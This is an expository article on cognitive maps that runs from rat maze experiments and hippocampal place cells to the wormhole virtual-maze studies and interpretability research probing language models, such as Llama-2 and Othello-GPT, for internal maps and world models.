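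In his best-known experiment, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked the route and opened a fan of straight paths. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), rats that had only learned responses should have taken path 9 or 10, which were most like the old route. Rats with a map should have taken path 6, which pointed towards the food, and the rats in the experiment did. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a review in Korean, warns that psychology textbooks do not mention the follow-up studies, so readers take the result as final. Even if the result is sound, it shows only that the rats had learned the direction of the food from one starting point, whereas a map would also have given them the direction from elsewhere.

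The neuroscientist John O'Keefe and the psychologist Lynn Nadel proposed in 1978 that the hippocampus contains the map. In a summary of their book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) call Tolman's use of the idea "loose and ill-defined". Their map is a set of representations of places, connected by rules that give the distances and directions between them. An animal builds it by exploring and can then use it to reach a place by any available route.

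They do not attribute every success in a maze to the map. Suppose a rat always finds food in the right arm of a T-shaped maze. It may learn to go to a place in the room, to turn right, or to approach something it can see near the food, and each strategy leads to the same arm. If experimenters move the starting arm to the opposite side of the crosspiece, a rat that has learned to turn right will go to the wrong arm, but one that has learned the place will turn left to reach it.

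On their theory, only the strategy of going to a place uses the map, so animals with a damaged hippocampus should do badly when a task depends on that strategy and well when the strategy gets in the way. These animals are almost always worse than healthy ones at complex mazes, but they learn faster to avoid shocks by running back and forth between two compartments, because healthy animals hesitate to return to a place where they have just been in danger. This is good evidence that the hippocampus contributes information about places, though it does not show what form the information takes.

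O'Keefe and Nadel's book describes a cognitive map as information that an animal can act on and from which it could reconstruct a map-like image, not as a picture in the brain that looks like the place. The geographer Roger Downs and the psychologist David Stea had already taken a similar view in *Cognitive maps and spatial behavior* (1973), where a cognitive map does the job of a map but need not have the form of one. O'Keefe and Nadel make a stronger claim about geometry. They say the brain comes equipped to impose a three-dimensional Euclidean framework, the ordinary geometry taught in school, on experience. This claim is about which distances and directions the map can represent, not what the tissue looks like.

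Other researchers thought that even this kind of map was too complete. *Modeling Spatial Knowledge* (Kuipers, 1978) describes a computer model in which a cognitive map consists of several kinds of representation, each allowing for partial knowledge. For example, a newcomer may know that a street leads to the station without knowing how long it is or where it bends. A drawn map cannot omit these details, because every line on paper has a length and a shape. Kuipers published a critique of the "map in the head" metaphor in 1982.

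The word "map" also suggests that someone is looking at it. Nautilus' *There's No Homunculus in Our Brain Who Guides Us* quotes the neuroscientist Richard Morris, who warns that because people get information from maps by looking at them, the metaphor implies a little person inside the brain. *Multiple representations of space underlying behavior* (1982) argues that a map is meaningless without a process for using it, so it presents algorithms along with its proposal, a "world graph" of situations the animal has met.

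### Place cells and grid cells

The main physiological evidence for the theory comes from place cells, which O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported in 1971. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires mostly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. A cell may fire more than 20 times a second inside its field and less than once a minute elsewhere. The field does not usually depend on a single landmark. According to O'Keefe and Nadel, two or three cues in the right arrangement are enough to identify a place, and most places have many such sets of cues. It is therefore reasonable to say that the cell's activity represents a place rather than a particular sight.

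Grid cells, discovered in 2005 in the nearby entorhinal cortex, each fire at many points that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Some researchers think this pattern gives the brain a coordinate system. Neuroscience News' *Virtual ‘moonwalk’ for science reveals distortions in spatial memory* reports that the pattern becomes irregular when a rat moves through a trapezoidal box instead of a square one. Christian Doeller and colleagues reasoned that if the brain relies on this system, people should also remember positions less accurately in a trapezoid, and they found distortions in a virtual reality experiment. The evidence is indirect, since a trapezoid may be harder to learn for other reasons.

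The words "map" and "grid" describe where the animal is when the cells fire, not where the cells are. Neighbouring place cells in the hippocampus do not generally have neighbouring place fields, and their fields can be at opposite ends of a room. Cells with overlapping fields can be far apart in the tissue. A cell with a field in one room may stay silent in another, so no fixed arrangement of cells could match the layout of every place the animal knows.

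The brain can work out a position however the cells are arranged. Suppose three place cells have fields centred 1, 2 and 3 metres along a track, and they fire 5, 15 and 0 times in a second. The average of the three positions, weighted by firing rate, is (5 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 0 × 3) / 20 = 1.75 metres. This calculation uses each cell's field and firing rate but not its location in the brain.

The published pictures of place cells and grid cells look like maps. Their layout comes from a plan of the floor, on which researchers mark the rat's position each time a cell fires.

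Place cells therefore provide evidence of spatial content without a map-like arrangement of tissue. They do not show whether the content as a whole is map-like, because they could belong either to a system that locates every place in a single coordinate system or to one that records only how places connect.

### Mazes with wormholes

In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017) tested three accounts of what people learn when they explore. In a Euclidean map, every place has coordinates in a single system. A topological graph contains only places and the paths between them, like a diagram of an underground railway. A labelled graph adds approximate path lengths and junction angles, which need not be consistent with one another.

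Suppose someone walks 3 metres from a well to a clock, turns through a right angle and walks 4 metres to a sink. In a Euclidean map, the sink must then be 5 metres from the well in a straight line. A labelled graph could contain these two paths and also a straight path of 2 metres from the sink to the well, a combination that no flat map can fit. Anderson's argument that one code can mimic another requires a translation for every state, and an inconsistent graph has no exact translation into coordinates. An experiment that gives people inconsistent experiences can therefore help to distinguish Euclidean maps from labelled graphs.

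Warren and colleagues built a virtual hedge maze, 11 metres square, with a home position and eight objects. Participants wore a headset and walked around a real room. One version had two invisible "wormholes", which moved people 6 or 10 metres to another part of the maze and turned them 90 degrees relative to the maze. The views at the two ends matched, so people saw no jump.

Participants explored for eight minutes and then practised walking from home to each object along paths without wormholes, which gave them consistent information about where the objects were. In the test, some participants walked between objects through the corridors. Others walked to one object, saw the maze disappear, and had to walk straight to where they remembered another object being. The three accounts predict different results in the wormhole maze.

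| Account | Is the wormhole maze harder to learn than an ordinary one? | Do people prefer shorter routes? | Where do people head when the maze disappears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean map | Yes | Yes | Towards the object's position as learned from home |
| Topological graph | No | No | In no consistent direction |
| Labelled graph | No | Yes | Towards its position as reached through the wormhole |
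| Result | No reliable difference | Yes, the wormhole route on 84 per cent of trials | On average 37 degrees towards the wormhole position, out of an expected 45 |

In the ordinary maze, people's average error was only 4 degrees. The Euclidean map and the labelled graph both predict this, so accurate shortcuts in a normal environment do not show that people have a Euclidean map.

The wormhole group's shortcuts also conflicted with one another. On a map, the direction from a cactus to a bookcase is opposite to the direction from the bookcase to the cactus. The directions this group took were an average of 75 degrees away from opposite, compared with 9 degrees in the ordinary maze. In a second experiment with 11 people, participants put two objects in the wrong order in 66 per cent of cases, as if part of the map had folded over. Nobody in the first experiment reported noticing a wormhole or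 anything else odd about the space, and only one person in the second did.

Warren and colleagues suggest that people who come out of a wormhole and recognise an object start measuring afresh from there, and so miss the inconsistency. Later, they work out a shortcut by adding up the lengths and turns along a remembered path, which may go through the wormhole. Other experiments support parts of this account. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) found that people typically took the shortest path in metres rather than a longer one with equivalent connections, so they must know something about distances. In *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge*, Ericson and Warren (2020) compared three virtual mazes with different geometric properties and again favoured the graph.

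Defenders of cognitive maps can reply that people form a distorted map, with the area around the wormhole squeezed together. Warren and colleagues answer that even a distorted map must give each object a single position. If people had averaged the object's two positions, their shortcuts would have shifted about halfway towards the wormhole position, but they shifted by 83 per cent in the first experiment and 94 per cent in the second. However, the statistical comparison that favours the graph by more than 100 to 1 is with an undistorted map, which predicts no shift.

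Later modelling of the wormhole data tested a more serious alternative, a flat map built from a labelled graph by finding positions that fit the graph's distances and angles as well as possible. This map cannot represent the wormhole maze correctly, but it predicted people's behaviour about as well as the graph did. Its coordinates also make it quick to estimate a shortcut and to combine different sources of information.

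Another laboratory's data favour a representation without a single consistent geometry. Glennerster (2020), in *Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments*, compared two models of how people point in mazes with wormholes. One was a distorted map, and the other, which fit the data better, also allowed regions to rotate independently. So the experiments are strong evidence against an accurate Euclidean map of these mazes, but researchers still disagree about whether people use a distorted one.

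The dispute concerns only part of O'Keefe and Nadel's theory. Their description of places connected by distances and directions would also be consistent with a labelled graph, but the wormhole results challenge their further claim that the brain fits these places into a Euclidean framework.

### A world map from a language model

Researchers look for maps in language models by fitting probes, which are simple decoders, to the models' activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used Meta's Llama-2 models, which are now several generations old and have 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They gave a model the name of a place or person and saved the activations at the last piece of the name. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this gives 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe estimates a place's latitude by multiplying each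 number by a weight and adding the results. It estimates longitude the same way, with a second set of weights.

Let *A* be a table with one row of activations for each place, and let *Y* be a table of the places' true coordinates. The fitting procedure chooses the weights *W* that minimise

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The first part is the total squared error. The second part penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in its examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark then tested each probe on names they had left out of the fitting.

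Gurnee and Tegmark's data included 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives their *R*² as 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. An *R*² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark described their findings as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

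Their paper shows a plot of the world in which dots for individual places form recognisable continents. The researchers plotted the probe's longitude estimate for each place on the horizontal axis and its latitude estimate on the vertical axis, then coloured each dot by the place's true continent. The activations have no top or left side, so if the researchers had trained the probe on coordinates rotated by 90 degrees, its total error would have been the same and the plotted world would have appeared on its side.

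The plot shows that researchers can recover coordinates from the activations. Two further claims are that the model has a spatial code, in which differences between activations systematically follow differences in position, and that it uses such a code to answer questions. The evidence for these claims varies in strength.

### Coordinates from the company words keep

A probe might recover coordinates because places in the same region appear in similar texts. Barenholtz tested this with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that often occur near it. Barenholtz represented each place by averaging the lists for the words in its name, without running the name through a language model. Probes fitted to these averages reached an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

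The embeddings contain clues to location that are not coordinates. In the embedding space, places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while places further west were closer to the names of American universities. "Dengue", the name of a tropical disease, was among the words closest to southern places.

An average of word lists cannot distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used embeddings with a separate list for each Wikipedia article. The next table compares these with the small open model Pythia-2.8B and the smallest Llama-2 on places that have article embeddings. The last column shows how well each probe orders places within the same country, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

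| What the probe reads | *R*² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Article embeddings | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

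Article embeddings have an advantage over the models because Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place. Even so, they show that much of the original result can be obtained from fixed word associations alone. Llama-2 does better, mostly because of the processing in its layers, since averages of its input embeddings did about as well as the static embeddings. On year of death, the article embeddings reached an *R*² of 0.80 and Llama-2 reached 0.82, a difference too small to be reliable.

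### Countries or coordinates?

Gurnee and Tegmark's results could look impressive even if the model had learned little more than each place's country. Barenholtz calculated the *R*² from predicting that every place lies at the average position of places in its country. It was 0.96, higher than Llama-2's, although this method puts Marseille and Lille in the same spot. For historical figures, predictions based only on the century of death had an *R*² that rounds to 1.00. Within centuries, Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of just 0.12 with the true years, so the probe's success is poor evidence of a detailed timeline.

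Llama-2's activations contain more information about a place's location than just its country. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that could be predicted from a place's country and fitted a new probe to the rest. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated with actual latitude at 0.55 and longitude at 0.53. Some of this finer information was also in the static embeddings, but removing their contribution lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39.

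Barenholtz ran a harder test, fitting probes to places on four continents and testing them on the fifth. For every kind of representation, the predictions were worse than guessing the average position. When the Americas were left out, the Llama-2 probe's median error there was about 150 degrees of longitude. This counts against a single pair of directions for latitude and longitude that works the same way everywhere.

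It does not rule out a spatial code. The probe had to extrapolate far beyond its examples, and if the code is curved or organised region by region, a linear probe might work only where it was trained. A model might also resemble a labelled graph, with useful relations between nearby places but no common coordinates, though these experiments do not test that. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and newer models may do better. For dates, Llama-2 already generalised somewhat, with an *R*² of 0.19 on periods missing from the training data, while all the static embeddings scored below zero.

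### Does the model use the coordinates?

Barenholtz did not test whether the models use this information, which would require intervening on their activations. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers moved language models' activations along directions that probes had linked to latitude and longitude. For Tokyo, for example, they could move the activations toward or away from the values that fit its true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at completing sentences about which country a city is in, while moving them closer improved performance by a much smaller amount.

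This is evidence that something along those directions affects the answers. It may be country rather than position, because a probe for coordinates also picks up which country a place is in, and the models had to name the country. Damage is also easier to cause than a specific change, since many disturbances can make a model worse. A better test would be to ask the model which of two towns in the same country is further north. If the model uses latitude, a push along the latitude direction should change the answer, while an equally large push along the longitude direction should have little effect.

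Instead of geography, some recent work studies arrangements of objects described in the prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted probes to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, as it processed sentences that placed one object above, below, left or right of another. The probes identified the relation accurately in all but the lowest layers. But the sentences state the relation outright, so a probe could succeed by detecting a word such as "left".

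*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) makes this explanation less likely. Its probes were trained on simple, controlled descriptions of layouts but also worked on more natural ones in English, French, Italian and Spanish, so they did not depend on one English word. Shifting the activations in the model's middle layers along the probes' directions made the correct answer more or less likely, depending on which way they were shifted. This is stronger evidence that the model uses these directions than damaging them alone would provide. However, the experiment concerns relations that the model has just read about, and a model could use these without having coordinates for Tokyo.

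## The board inside a game-playing language model

A language model's internal states are easier to study when it plays a board game than when it answers a question about Tokyo, because a short program can compute the exact position after every move. Researchers can then compare that position with what they find in the model's activations. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in the game of Othello. Two papers from 2022 and 2023 decoded the board from its activations but reached different conclusions about the model's code for the board, because they described the same discs with different variables.

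### A model trained on lists of moves

Two people play Othello with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs start in the centre. A player must place each new disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The discs in between then change colour. One move can change discs along several lines, and the player who placed a disc may not own it a few moves later.

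Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in a game from the earlier ones, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares is a "word" in the model's vocabulary, and a game is a list of these words. The model is never given the rules, a picture of the board, or even the fact that C4 is next to B4. Each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers for every move.

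The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

### Probing for black and white

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They tried linear probes, like the ones for latitude and longitude, and a non-linear probe, a small neural network that can combine activations in more complicated ways. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be right about 53 per cent of the time.

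| Probe | Lowest error rate, trained model | Lowest error rate, untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4 per cent | 26.7 per cent |
| Non-linear | 1.7 per cent | 25.4 per cent |

They concluded that the model represents the board in a way that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

Researchers chose the layout of the boards in the published figures, as they did for the world map plotted from Llama-2. But when Li and colleagues plotted each square's probe weights as a point, neighbouring squares formed a rough grid that resembled the board. Probes for the untrained model gave a jumbled version of the same grid, however, and Li and colleagues suggest that the shape may only reflect correlations between neighbouring squares.

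The researchers edited the model's activations to test whether it uses the decoded board. They picked one disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe decoded it as the opposite colour. They repeated this in later layers, because those layers also receive information from before the edit. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared these with the model's eight most probable moves and counted the moves that were wrongly included or left out. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The model could therefore predict legal moves for positions that could not have occurred in its training data.

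### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then identified the state of a square with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent with the old labels.

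These labels suit the task because Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023).

Nanda's blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* suggests why the old colour labels needed a non-linear probe. The activations may contain two variables, whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine", that together determine the disc's colour.

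| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

The disc is white when exactly one of the statements "black is to move" and "the disc is mine" is true. Logicians call this relation an exclusive-or. Let *t* be 1 if black is to move and 0 otherwise, and let *m* be 1 if the disc is mine and 0 otherwise. A linear probe computes *at* + *bm*, with weights *a* and *b*, and answers "white" if the result is greater than a threshold *c*. To get all four cases right, it would have to meet four conditions:

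- White to move, yours: the disc is black, so 0 ≤ *c*.
- Black to move, yours: the disc is white, so *a* > *c*.
- White to move, mine: the disc is white, so *b* > *c*.
- Black to move, mine: the disc is black, so *a* + *b* ≤ *c*.

The two middle conditions imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*c*. Since *c* is not negative, *a* + *b* must be greater than *c*, which contradicts the last condition. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75 per cent if they are equally likely. It can do this with *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, which fails only when black is to move and the disc is mine. A non-linear probe can compute *t* + *m* − 2*tm*, which is 1 for white discs and 0 for black ones. A linear probe can find out whether the disc is mine by reading *m* alone.

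The measured accuracy of about 75 per cent includes empty squares, so it is not an example of this limit. If about 53 per cent of squares are empty, a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 76 per cent. The linear probes with the old labels may have done little more than this.

Nanda offers the exclusive-or explanation as speculation, but another of his results supports it. A linear probe for black and white is almost perfect when trained only on positions where the same player is to move. It also works fairly well on the other positions if its answers are reversed. The explanation predicts this, because "mine" always means the same colour when the turn is fixed.

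### Different content or different code?

Othello-GPT has no information about the colours of the discs, because its training data would be the same if the first player used white discs instead of black. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the term "bridge principles" for the conventions that connect the model to the game, such as the one that links each word in its vocabulary to a square. The names of the colours are another convention that researchers supply. For the model, "black" could mean at most "belongs to the player who moved first", while "mine" means "belongs to the player who moves next".

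Representing a disc as the first player's has a different content from representing it as "mine" or "yours", just as thinking of Venus as the morning star differs from thinking of it as the evening star. If nobody captures the first player's disc, it remains the first player's for the rest of the game, but it switches between "mine" and "yours" as the turn passes.

Two records of a whole position, including whose turn it is, can have the same content in different codes. One could list the black discs, the white discs and which colour moves next. Another could list the discs of the player to move, the opponent's discs and which colour moves next. Each can be translated into the other without loss, as Anderson's mimicry argument requires, but the second makes legal moves easier to find because it already separates the player's own discs from the opponent's.

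Li and colleagues were therefore right that the activations contain the position of the discs, but they wrongly inferred a non-linear code from the failure of linear probes for variables that people find natural. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In their example, a model that calculates gravity has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The unit is a non-linear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

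A disc that changes owner also changes colour, so successful edits alone do not show whether the model uses ownership or colour. A better test would change the model's record of whose turn it is but not its record of which discs are "mine" and "yours". If later layers use ownership, the predicted moves should stay the same, but if they work out ownership from colour, the model should predict the other player's moves. Nanda has already found some evidence for ownership in a neuron (a single unit in the network) that responded when D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when the colours were reversed on even-numbered moves. In both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

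### What interventions add

A probe can be accurate because it has learned to do some of the computation itself. Nanda points out that a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and calculate the board from scratch. Linear probes reduce this risk, but even they can be accurate by using information much simpler than the full board.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the probes' accuracy could be explained by simpler information. A decoder that was given who had placed each disc, but did not calculate which discs had since changed colour, was right about 80 per cent of the time. In Garg's tests, the linear black-and-white probe reached only 74 per cent, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks captures. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe reached 99 per cent, which is good evidence that the activations contain the results of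 captures.

An intervention tests whether the rest of the model uses this information. Li and colleagues had used a complicated editing method, and Nanda was wary of it because such methods can push a model far from its normal operation. Nanda and colleagues instead added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer. The predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner, about as few as with the older method, and 0.02 when they removed a disc.

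Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, show how far decoding and editing can come apart. They trained the same kind of model on standard Othello and three simplified versions. In two of them, a player can place a disc next to any of their own discs. In two, discs never change colour. Brodjian and colleagues edited the activations in two ways:

- *Probe edit:* They made the smallest change that would move a linear probe's answer to the new board.
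- *Replacement:* They trained a small network to produce activations from a board, then used it to overwrite the model's activations in one layer.

In the next table, a probe that always chose the most common answer for each square would score 0, and one that decoded the board perfectly would score 1. The edit scores run from −1, if the predictions still fit the old board, to +1, if they fit the new one.

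| Rules | Probe score, list of moves only | Probe score, trained model | Probe edit | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, discs change colour | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no colour changes | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no colour changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The probe can decode the board in the last row perfectly, but editing that board has almost no effect on the model's predictions. Under these rules, every game fills the same chequered pattern in a different order, so a square's position determines the colour of its disc. The model never needs to represent colour separately, and the probe can recover it from the list of occupied squares.

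A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. In the version with adjacent placement and no colour changes, replacement worked well (+0.86) when Brodjian and colleagues trained the replacement network for a single point in the game. The first attempt may have failed because the method was poor rather than because the model did not use the board.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In standard Othello, both kinds of edit worked best after the fourth and fifth of the eight layers and failed from the sixth onwards, yet Nanda and colleagues' linear probes were still more than 99 per cent accurate near the end of the model. By then the model has apparently already used its representation of the board to work out the legal moves, so editing that representation is too late to affect its predictions.

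### One board or many local rules?

Evidence that the model uses the board does not show how it works out the board or the legal moves. It could apply general rules across the whole board or many rules for particular squares.

Nanda and colleagues found an early sign that the board only partly explained the model's predictions. From about the middle of a game, the model often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes first recovered the complete board. Perhaps simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. But edits to the board changed the predictions even at that stage, so the model was still using it.

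Later work found some of the local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues identified in 2024. It responds when a player has just played A4 and discs are on B4 and C4, and it pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. This rule can be wrong, because the move may have captured discs along another line and none along the row. Other parts of the model then have to correct the mistake.

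Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree uses yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how strongly the neuron responds. Short trees predicted the responses of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well (*R*² above 0.7). Many of these neurons detect patterns that make a move legal, such as a particular diagonal of discs.

They then switched off the neurons for one pattern. Excluding squares near the centre, when that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 8 per cent. The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions their rules describe, but the move often remained fairly probable without them, so the model must have other ways of predicting it.

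The local rules work alongside a record of the board. Singh and colleagues report that earlier layers seem to build this record across many neurons, and that the rule-like neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. Their decision trees worked about as well with the board decoded from the model as with the real one. These results are consistent with many local rules helping to build the record and many others using it. Other researchers have found mechanisms that track changes of ownership across the game, so local rules are not the whole process.

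The two stages also overlap. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which some layers are still writing the board while others already use it. This would explain why Li and colleagues got better results when they edited several layers.

*MetaOthello* (2026) studied a single model trained on several versions of Othello with different rules. Brodjian and colleagues report that the model largely shared one representation of the board across the versions, and that probes trained on one version could be used to edit that representation in another.

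### Is it a world model?

Many writers say that Othello-GPT has a "world model", but they mean different things by the term. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses. In the weak sense, a system has a world model if researchers can decode the state of the world from its activations. In the strong sense, the world model must also be coherent, affect the system's behaviour and work in new situations. By this standard, most of the evidence about large language models supports a world model only in the weak sense, but Othello-GPT can qualify in the strong sense if it was trained on enough random games.

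*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested coherence without looking at activations. If two openings lead to the same board, a coherent model should predict the same next moves after both. It should also distinguish openings that lead to different boards. A model trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that led to the same board as different. The championship model also failed immediately when the test forced it to depart from its usual moves, while the model trained on random games continued to play almost perfectly.

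Random games may force a model to learn the rules because they contain no strategy to make some moves easier to predict. The amount of data may also matter, since Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 championship games. Even so, their non-linear probes recovered about 90 per cent of squares from the championship model. A model can therefore contain a mostly accurate board at each step without treating the same position consistently.

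In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar representations of the board. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn world models. The finding shows that the result is not specific to Othello-GPT. But similar representations need not share a code, and their similarity does not show that the models use them.

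If a world model has to work like a simulator, Othello-GPT falls short even with random games. A simulator stores a board and updates it after every move. Othello-GPT cannot pass its finished board back to its first layer for the next move, and Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers, one for each move in a full game. So it has to work out each position from the list of moves and partial results it computed earlier. The edits also change only the next prediction. To make a change last, Brodjian and colleagues had to rewrite the model's record of earlier moves too.

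Some commentators have drawn wider conclusions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Othello-GPT a compelling example of an internal model of something external. The AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded from the Othello work that "LLMs build world models", and linked this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT has more than a correlation that only researchers can use, but limits any claim of understanding to the domain in which the model was tested. It adds that a system can reason well with a model it has learned and still be unable to learn another in the same way. The edits show that Othello-GPT can use a board position it has never encountered, but they do not test whether it could work out the rules of a new game.

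## Two meanings of "feature" in language models

The researchers who studied Othello-GPT knew what to look for, because the rules of Othello determine which facts about the board matter. Nobody has a list of the facts that matter in ordinary text, so researchers who study large language models often look first for recurring patterns in a model's activations and then ask what each pattern represents. They call these patterns "features", but they also use the word for the properties of the text that the patterns represent.

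### In the network or in the input

In the blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams points out this double use in two influential papers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies a network that classifies photographs. It states that "features are connected by weights", the adjustable numbers that link one layer of a network to the next, so its features must be parts of the network. But it also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", and those features are in the photograph.

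Their glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning a rule that gives one number for each photograph. It also describes the features of a neural network as directions (weighted combinations of neurons in a layer) and often single neurons. These definitions can lead to different conclusions when someone compares two networks. The networks have no neurons in common, but a neuron in one could give the same number for every photograph as a neuron in the other. The networks would then share a feature if a feature is a function, but not if it is a neuron.

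In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mostly use "feature" for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. But Williams finds a passage where they call curve detectors a feature, and a curve detector is a neuron. In their experiments, a single symbol has both meanings. They trained very small networks on lists of made-up numbers and called each number a feature. The numbers are the small network's input, but they also describe them as the activations of an imagined larger network. They considered three definitions of "feature" and treated their preferred one as provisional.

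*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosophers' terms "vehicle" and "content" instead, because they separate two research questions. The first is which contents a model learns to represent. For example, it might represent causes and effects in the world, or only which words tend to occur together. The second is which vehicles carry those contents, such as single neurons or directions involving many neurons, and how the vehicles for objects and properties combine into a vehicle for a whole fact.

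A reader of Williams's post replied that the habit may be hard to stop. The reader also thought the two meanings were fairly easy to keep apart, because in both cases a feature is a part of something that somebody has divided up. The reader thought another ambiguity was more confusing. Researchers can identify features by statistical patterns in the activations at one place in the network, or by their effect on the entire computation, and the two methods may not find the same things.

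Using "feature" for both vehicles and contents is harmless as long as each vehicle has one content and each content has one vehicle. Olah and colleagues found an exception, a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This neuron is one feature if the word refers to vehicles and three if it refers to contents.

### Contents as directions

According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons with a single clear content seem to be rare in large language models, so researchers look for vehicles made up of many neurons. They usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network represents a content as a direction in the space of its activations, and the whole activation is the sum of the vectors for all the contents present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two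 numbers per word. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), the activation for "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5).

The hypothesis is about code, because it doesn't specify which contents get a direction. But Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what we take the features to be, as it did with the discs in Othello-GPT.

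A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold more than two contents if they rarely occur together. Suppose content A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), so that the three directions are spaced at equal angles. To measure how strongly a content is present, the network multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in that content's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

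- If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.
- If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network finds the right contents, but at half strength.
- If all three are present, their vectors cancel out and the network reads nothing.

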